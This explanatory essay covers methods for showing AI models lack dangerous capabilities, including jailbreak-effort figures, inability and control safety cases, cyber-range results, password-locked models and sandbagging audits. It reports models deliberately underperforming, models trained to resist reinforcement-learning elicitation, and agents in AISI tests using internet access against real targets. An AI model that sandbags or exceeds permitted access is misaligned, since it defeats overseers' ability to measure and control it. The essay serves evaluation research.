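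They call the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. For a specific reply, they can calculate it from the model's token probabilities even if it is far too small to show up in sampling. For a broad kind of behaviour, they have to sample many replies to each prompt. They then look at the prompts with the highest values. Writing $p$ for the elicitation probability, they convert it to a score $s = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$ and spreads out the very small values. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for floods and storms, suggests that for many distributions the share of prompts above a high score falls off exponentially:

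$$\ln \Pr(\text{score} > s) \approx b - a s.$$

They fit this straight line to the top of the sample and extend it to the score that only one prompt in $n$ would exceed, which gives a forecast of the worst prompt among $n$. Under this fit, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor.

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability (invented figures) |
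|---|---|
| 100, measured | $10^{-12}$ |
| 1,000, measured | $10^{-9}$ |
| 10,000, forecast | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 100,000, forecast | $8.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 1,000,000, forecast | $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ |

In this example the exponent shrinks by a quarter at each step, from 12 to 9 to 6.75. A tester who sampled one reply to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failure, and by the rule of three, any failure rate up to 0.3 percent would still be possible. The forecast gives a much more specific estimate, that the worst prompt among a million should produce a failure about once in 6,300 attempts.

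Jones and colleagues report that their method predicted several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. This makes it a credible way to estimate rare failures without the large samples that the rule of three requires. It gives an estimate, not a guarantee, because the line it extrapolates may bend beyond the last measured point. It also assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the tested ones. That is reasonable for millions of ordinary users from one month to the next, but a new jailbreak changes the population, and the forecast no longer applies.

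### The effort needed to defeat a safeguard

Even if determined attackers eventually succeed, a developer can still make a claim about how long it takes them. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours, while the four against the previous generation took an average of 27. The comparison is rough because there was only one success against the exchange classifier.

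The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a similar trend across developers in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but they were becoming harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

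The hours measure the effort of the first successful attacker, so a claim based on them doesn't cover someone who copies the finished jailbreak, which takes almost no effort until the developer blocks it. The hours also depend on the attacker's tools, as the experts who beat the two-stage system showed. Another limit, which Sharma and colleagues note, is that their bounty paid testers as soon as an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so testers had little reason to keep working on a stronger attack.

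## Arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks

If a model is too weak to do serious harm, an attacker who gets past every safeguard gains nothing dangerous, so its developer has less to fear from jailbreaks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues observed in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) that developers still relied mainly on this reasoning, often without stating it. Their paper tries to write the reasoning out in full as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Nuclear operators, railways and airlines already use safety cases.

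### The standard argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inability argument", which concludes that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer published its parameters and removed every restriction. This is a stronger conclusion than most of the inability claims in earlier sections. The argument has six steps.

1. A red team lists the strategies by which users, or the system itself, could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted the system.
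2. The red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe to run and chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned it (trained it further) to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at these tasks.
5. The system remains unable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
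6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with real attackers and with the system itself.

Only step 3 is a test result. The other steps determine how broadly that result applies, and some are hard to support. Clymer and colleagues expect any red team to miss some strategies, and they say researchers do not yet have a good understanding of when fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability.

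Unlike an inability argument, a control argument claims only that the system cannot cause the harm while the developer's filters, monitoring and other restrictions are in place. Anthropic's claim about Constitutional Classifiers is a control argument. A control argument must also assume that nobody can steal the model's parameters, because a thief could run the model without the restrictions. An inability argument would still hold after a theft. Either argument could fail if someone built software around the model that made it more capable.

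### A template for cyber risk

Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute), wrote a template that applies the inability argument to cyberattacks. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test, and lists "defeaters", which are reasons why a step might fail. The template contains no results for a real model.

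They develop one branch in detail, in which a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks to attack critical national infrastructure, such as a water supply. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The percentages in the last row are invented.

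| Step | Claim |
|---|---|
| Objective | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk |
| Risk model | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure |
| Proxy tasks | The model scores below apprentice level on two sets of exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them |
| Evaluation setting | The model works through the exercises as an agent, while an evaluator gives hints and adjusts the software around it |
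| Result | Apprentices solve 40 percent of the exercises, non-experts with a search engine solve 10 percent, and the model solves 15 percent |

The exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string. A program can grade them by comparing two strings, so the oracle for the test is almost beyond dispute, unlike the oracle for the original claim, which concerns damage to real infrastructure.

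The move from the objective to the risk model depends on testing the "easiest" harmful scenarios. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model incapable of these is unlikely to manage harder ones. This is usually true of people, who learn basic skills before advanced ones. But a model might be little help to a beginner and still be very good at one slow step in an expert's attack. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that AI could increase the number of attacks without making them more skilled, which a comparison of skill levels would miss. And the developer may not know every method of attack, because governments keep some secret.

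Nobody can list attacks that don't yet exist, so the template relies on the developer to monitor the model after release, revise the safety case if a new kind of attack appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm may come faster than the response, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because other people have copies. This part of the template therefore suits a model on the developer's own servers, but does not show that a model would be harmless if its parameters were published.

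Failing an exercise shows that a model cannot help with the real attacks in the risk model only if every model that could help would pass the exercise. An easy exercise that any competent attacker could solve is therefore good for ruling out this ability, even though passing it proves little. A very difficult or peculiar exercise is less suitable, because a dangerous model might fail it. If developers keep switching to harder exercises but leave the risk model unchanged, each failure is weaker evidence than the last that the model cannot help with a real attack.

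The apprentice baseline can also be wrong. Volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as criminals, and a developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose exercises the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues recommend asking outsiders to check the choice of exercises.

Finally, a score of 15 percent may understate what the model can do. Apart from deliberate underperformance by the model, the main danger is weak elicitation, where evaluators fail to bring out the model's full ability. If the attackers being considered are the most capable ones, Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators improve the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until no accidental failures remain and further effort brings little gain. Less effort may be enough if the attacker is a non-expert with $1,000. A state may have a private database of software flaws to train the model on, and the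 evaluator cannot match that training.

Even thorough elicitation covers only the methods known at the time. Suppose that six months after release, somebody publishes better scaffolding (software that helps a model plan, use tools and correct its mistakes), which raises the model's score from 15 to 45 percent. The claim would then be false, even though the model's parameters had not changed. Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring public leaderboards for such improvements and setting cautious thresholds to allow for unpublished ones.

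They also note that they treat each claim as either true or false, although a developer would hold each with some degree of confidence. If the argument depended on six independent assumptions, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all six were true would be only 74 percent. The chance that the model is safe could be higher, because a weak model is harmless even if the argument for its safety is poor.

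### When the score approaches the threshold

In *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a post introducing the template, AISI warned that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. In the invented example, better scaffolding would have to multiply a score of 15 percent by more than two and a half to reach apprentice level. A model that already scored 35 percent would have to improve by only a seventh, and a modest error in the baseline would matter just as much. AISI expected more capable systems to need arguments about safeguards as well.

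In early 2025, the publication Transformer quoted Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research tests safeguards, as predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year" (*The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*). Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expected developers to switch to control arguments, which claim that a model cannot do dangerous things while people are watching it closely.

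The prediction soon came true for biological weapons at one important threshold. Anthropic reported in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 that it could not rule out that the model could give the level of help with such weapons that its policy associates with stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. It released the model with those safeguards. Cyber capabilities took longer to reach a comparable point.

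### AISI's simulated networks

Capture-the-flag exercises test skills separately, but a real attack may require dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a company's whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours.

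In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

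The same tests show that a failure may reveal little about what a model can do. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure was poor evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. ARY News reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by the following month, a newer version of the model had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

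AISI also limited the models to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. Some earlier models had only five attempts with the full budget, and a model that succeeds on 30 percent of attempts has about a one in six chance of failing all five. A claim that a model cannot complete the range should therefore include both the token limit and the number of attempts.

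In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for attackers to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

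| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved it in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved it in all 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models' only instruction was to take administrative control of the research part of the network. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools. However, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes several conditions that made the task easier. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond, and one set of Windows defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A fault in the router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's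 National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

These caveats weaken the claim that the two Astra models can defeat real defences, but they do not support the claim that the models cannot. That would require evidence that the models fail under conditions at least as favourable as an attacker's. AISI regards the results as a minimum because a larger budget, better scaffolding or human guidance could improve them. It also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results are relevant to an inability argument but do not show what an ordinary customer can get the public versions to do.

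Testers are finding it harder to give a model everything an attacker would have. AISI used to provide internet access in some cyber tests to match an attacker's resources, but in a small number of runs the agents used it against real targets. AISI announced tighter controls on that access in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The controls make testing safer, but a model that fails under them might still succeed for an attacker who gives it open internet access.

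### The margin of safety

Clymer and colleagues rate capability tests as potentially strong evidence if the developer can show that the system is far from having the dangerous ability. Their example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A critic would have to explain how new scaffolding could turn such a weak model into a capable attacker. For models like this, the argument is clear and easy to test, and it doesn't rely on refusal training, filters or security. Writing out the argument also helps a critic identify which step they reject, whether the choice of attacker, the exercises or the amount of elicitation.

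But Clymer and colleagues rate the argument's scalability as weak. They expect any system that could automate half of all cognitive work to also have some of the dangerous abilities, such as earning money and copying itself online. Developers therefore cannot use the argument for the most useful models, which are the ones they most want to release.

This argument may also fail with little notice. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. A pass-or-fail record would not have shown the margin shrinking between them. Clymer and colleagues recommend also measuring performance on parts of a task and on easier versions of it. For example, Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones range, but it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, which was a sign that the margin was already small. AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy suggests that even specialists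 can't yet reliably estimate how long a margin will last.

A developer can still use the tests as an alarm after the argument for safety has failed, as OpenAI did in its 2026 assessments of Astra.

### "Ruled out", "not ruled out" and "present"

Several AI companies have policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards. A company can say it has ruled out a capability only if it has an inability argument for that threshold, and it needs a demonstration, or results close enough to one, to say the capability is present. "Not ruled out" means that test results no longer support the claim that the model lacks the capability, but nobody has yet shown that the model has it.

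Under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them, at all levels of severity and without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

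To rule out the Critical level, OpenAI would have to show that a model meets neither condition, because meeting either one is enough to establish the capability.

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent. It took these steps before anyone had established that the model was dangerous.

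On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The score is weaker evidence of that ability because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one case in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded by recalling a different one.

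OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it, and during the test found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws. Whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. Zero Energy later provided outside evidence for the other condition, because the models had only a general goal and worked out their own route through a network that was hardened, though simulated.

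OpenAI also retired its internal capture-the-flag test, because models had become too good for it to distinguish between them. Exercises like those Goemans and colleagues proposed in 2024 could no longer support a claim that OpenAI's best models cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. The company now relies on a control argument. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also uses filters and monitoring, limits who can use the most advanced cyber abilities, and encrypts the stored parameters to guard against theft.

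### Higher thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

When a developer can no longer argue that a model falls below one capability threshold, it often argues that the model falls below a higher one. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry, but not as Critical. High concerns helping novices with known threats, while Critical concerns helping experts with new threats or doing the whole job without people. The High designation is partly precautionary. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

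One of the three depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra scored 63 percent on a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the threshold of 80 percent. The score rose to 90 percent when OpenAI counted every refusal or partly withheld answer as a success. Counting them this way is the cautious choice for an inability claim, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

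For the Critical level, OpenAI used four prediction tasks and included a version of the model trained not to refuse.

| Prediction task | Threshold | Best Astra score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

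Astra missed all four thresholds, three of them by a wide margin. But as in the cyber template, these failures rule out the Critical level only if a model must do well at such predictions to give an expert dangerous help. OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary. It also acknowledges that the coronavirus task is less relevant to threats than the problem it stands in for, and that the viruses in the last task infect only bacteria.

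A test that OpenAI was retiring shows how a low score can mislead. Models had to find the one protein in each group of five that binds to a target, without being told there was only one. Astra scored zero, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent. Picking at random would be right 20 percent of the time, so the zero may reflect how Astra approached the task more than what it knew. Some unfinished versions of Astra had worked out from the name of a setting in the test software that there was a single answer.

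Anthropic draws a similar line between help with known chemical and biological weapons (its CB-1 threshold) and help with novel ones (CB-2). In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about the more capable Claude Mythos 5.1, mainly because experts who tested that model found it lacking in strategic judgement, original ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Such expert testing is closer to the real threat than a multiple-choice test, but it depends on the opinions of a few people. One automated test, on designing RNA sequences, limited the model to a million tokens, a hundredth of what AISI allowed on The Last Ones. The tasks are very different, but a low score under that limit doesn't show how much better the model would do with more tokens.

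The wording of the threshold can also change. CB-2 once referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company documents, records that Anthropic redefined it in version 3.3 of its policy as the ability to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, although it thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That judgement would have been harder to defend under the earlier wording, so anyone who claims that a model is below CB-2 has to specify which version of the policy they are using.

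## Fine-tuning to find hidden ability: password-locked models and gpt-oss

A model may score low on a capability test because it lacks the ability, because the testers failed to bring the ability out (under-elicitation), or because it underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). Only the first explanation supports an inability argument.

The inability argument relies on fine-tuning to rule out the other two explanations, so it works only if fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability a model has. This is hard to check on ordinary models because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, sandbagging means performing below the model's real capability, which testers may not know. Researchers have therefore built models that hide an ability of known size.

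### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A prompt that supplies the capability itself, such as one containing a French–English dictionary for a translation task, doesn't count as reasonable. A capability is hidden from a developer who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

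To create a hidden capability, Greenblatt and colleagues took a strong model and a much weaker one and collected answers from both. They then fine-tuned the strong model on the combined set

$$D = \{(x,\ y_{\text{weak}})\} \cup \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\ y_{\text{strong}})\},$$

where $x$ is a question and $y_{\text{weak}}$ and $y_{\text{strong}}$ are the two models' answers. The resulting model answers well when the password surrounds the question and imitates the weak model when it doesn't. In the coding experiment, for instance, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion. Since the experimenters know the password, they can measure the hidden ability exactly, and then see how much of it an elicitation method recovers without the password.

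Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, provided that the training repeated it many times. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Demonstrations from one area of maths also restored performance in the others, often even when each area had its own password.

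Fine-tuning recovered less of the hidden ability when the demonstrations were poor. After training on answers from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell well short of their performance with the password, and more examples did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Even good demonstrations did not fully restore the ability to explain faults in code, probably because the hidden skill had come from reinforcement learning and was better than the demonstrations.

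For some dangerous tasks, nobody can write a good demonstration, but a grader may still recognise a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successes. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems and the software trained it on the 64 best attempts, repeating this cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the lost performance on writing and criticising code. It worked less well on maths, because the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely solved the problems, which left few correct answers to reward.

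These models were small by 2026 standards, and their lock was artificial. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their strong models specifically for most of the tasks, and they warn that naturally hidden abilities may therefore be harder to bring out. In a toy experiment, networks that had learned the lock from the start of training did eventually unlock, but they needed two to four times as many examples as networks locked afterwards.

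### Later tests of hidden abilities

Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods on password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that these included prompts with worked examples, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning, and that the methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective. Researchers have also made the lock stronger with circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal activations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is absent.

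The UK AI Security Institute and two partners ran a more realistic test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and another tried to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but some had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

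The testers first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed Cedar, which had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, and wrongly concluded that all three honest models were hiding ability. One of these was a small public model padded with layers that did nothing. It looked larger than it was, so the testers expected more from it and became suspicious when it did badly.

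They then had another 80 hours, during which they could train the models. Training on a single correct solution to a test question was enough to restore Cedar's hidden performance, and they correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging. They still got only two models right, partly because they ran out of time to try the method on the tool-using tasks where Oak was sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, it restored Oak's hidden performance too.

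A developer claiming inability has an easier job than these testers because it doesn't need to know whether the model was sandbagging. It can train the model on each test and use the higher score, as Taylor and colleagues recommend in the short term. But the training has to match the test. Oak hid its ability only on a set of hacking exercises, and training it on demonstrations from other tasks had no effect on its performance on them. Training both models not to refuse cut refusals almost to zero, but their test scores generally fell too.

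Jang and colleagues found a more serious weakness in reinforcement learning. They trained models to follow a deliberate strategy of failing at certain biosecurity or AI research tasks, and then tried to recover the abilities with reinforcement learning. The models resisted while still doing well on related tasks. This is possible because in reinforcement learning the model produces its own training data. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and scores each answer relative to the rest of its group:

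$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If every answer in the group fails, all the rewards are equal, and the algorithm has no reason to prefer any of them. Suppose that a model which is holding back lets slip a correct answer once in a million attempts. In a run of 8,000 attempts, the chance that the algorithm ever sees one is 0.8 percent.

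Supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on the model's own attempts, and it quickly restored the abilities that reinforcement learning had missed. Jang and colleagues could also detect the locked models by monitoring their actions and written reasoning, or by adding random noise to their parameters. They had trained these models to resist reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models resist it. In a separate test, current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back during training when they had enough information about the training, but Jang and colleagues judge that these models show little tendency to act on such plans.

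Other work from 2026 tries to unlock models without retraining them. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) alters a model's activations using about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagged runs, and tests the method on eleven password-locked models, among others. But it gets the honest runs for those eleven by supplying the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knows the password does not need elicitation. Its method writes the opening of the model's answer instead, which recovers part of the ability and provides a basis for comparison. Both approaches need access to the model's internals, and as *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes, anyone with the parameters can already use supervised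 fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone who downloads the parameters can train the models to stop refusing harmful requests, so testing how often the released versions refuse would have been of little use for judging the risk. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, and they reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

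The researchers imagined an attacker who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data, and computing time worth seven figures in US dollars. In this role, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, using a web browser and a mixture of public, internal and machine-written data, and another for cybersecurity, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

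They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level of its Preparedness Framework. The table combines their results with figures from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
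| Long questions about the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline; the released model scored 0 because it refused |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% for the experts' consensus answer, 63% for an 80th-percentile expert | Between the two |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below the baseline, and below the median expert's 42% |
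| Finding mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below the baseline |

In Wallace and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice questions and did worse on the other three tests. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the model did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

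Training made less difference in cybersecurity. The original model never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned version scored three points below o3. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on long commands or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of them. No model solved any of OpenAI's five simulated networks unaided. Wallace and colleagues mention some success with hints, while the model card reports none. This may be because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card covers the release version.

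OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area even after this training. Wallace and colleagues added that releasing the model might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public but would not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

### How far the conclusion reaches

OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss stays below High and that it adds little to what open models could already do. The evidence for the first claim depends heavily on comparisons with o3 and on a few difficult tests. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, noted that o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so it considered performance on the fourth, ProtocolQA, especially important. There was also little room between o3 and High, since OpenAI was already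 treating ChatGPT Agent, released a few weeks before gpt-oss, as High in biology.

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process", and later said that it sets internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not tell METR what they are or how it chose them. An outside reader can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from High.

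The review was narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could only suggest changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. OpenAI also reviewed METR's account before publication and had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, although METR says its conclusions did not change. METR made 17 recommendations. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. METR considers five of its six most urgent requests met and the sixth, on the criteria for High, only partly addressed. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all outside reviewers. It declined, for example, to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every test, because it had partly tried this and expected little gain.

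OpenAI said it asked outsiders to review its method and results, not to repeat the work, because the training was so expensive. So before the release, no independent group had tried to make the model more dangerous with a comparable budget. Anyone could try after the release, but by then OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker might do better. Their training datasets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown software flaws, and their agents used simple tools. An attacker might also restore some of the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. However, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without the same reduction in biological data, which they consider partial evidence that restoring the material would not bring quick gains.

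METR observes that a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own purposes and publish the result, which others could then misuse. OpenAI left this case out of its threat model.

Later work on sandbagging adds another reservation, since Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues modelled their biosecurity experiment on this set-up, and their locked models resisted the training. If gpt-oss had been sandbagging in the same way, OpenAI's training might not have revealed it. There is no evidence that it was, and large gains on some biology tests show that the training did bring out hidden performance. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which did not improve the scores. A similar check in biology would have strengthened the result.

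The claim about other open models depends more directly on the date, because the same gpt-oss scores would have supported it less well a few weeks earlier. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through the testing, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI's follow-up comparison found these models competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which supported the conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

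Wallace and colleagues also did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools. Although this made the comparison uneven, it probably exaggerated what gpt-oss would add, because the other models looked weaker than they could be. The larger problem is that every developer can argue that its own model adds little risk. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the small increases may still eventually reach the High level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say developers should consider absolute risk too. They also expect that, at the current pace, even small open models may reach High.

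As stronger open models appear, gpt-oss adds even less to what an attacker can already get. But attackers also get better tools and data, which makes the claim that nobody can train gpt-oss up to High less secure. OpenAI used o3 to write some of the training examples for biology, and an attacker in late 2026 could use a much stronger model. AISI's tests show the same change in cybersecurity, where closed models were by then taking over whole simulated company networks. A developer releasing an open model now would have to repeat OpenAI's August 2025 comparison against current models.

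### Eliciting an ability and teaching a new one

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model already has or teach it a new one. Suppose that after training on 100 examples, the chatbot in the nerve-agent case writes correct instructions. The developer was wrong to say that the model lacked the knowledge if the training only uncovered chemistry it already knew, but may have been right if the examples supplied that chemistry. Greenblatt and colleagues note that in most studies where fine-tuning undoes safety training, it isn't clear which happened. They built password-locked models partly to avoid this problem, because entering the password shows that the model already had the ability.

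Without a password, the number of training examples seems like a natural way to tell whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. One solved programming problem cannot teach a model to solve thousands of others, so a model that improves greatly on new problems after training on one must already have had most of the skill. Teaching the skill to a model that lacked it would normally take far more data.

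But a single example can also teach a model something it could not do before. In the auditing game, one demonstration of tic-tac-toe raised the scores of most models, including honest ones, to nearly 100 percent. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen. On the hacking exercises, one example raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. An evaluator who attributed the whole 35-point gain to sandbagging would have greatly overestimated how much ability Oak was hiding.

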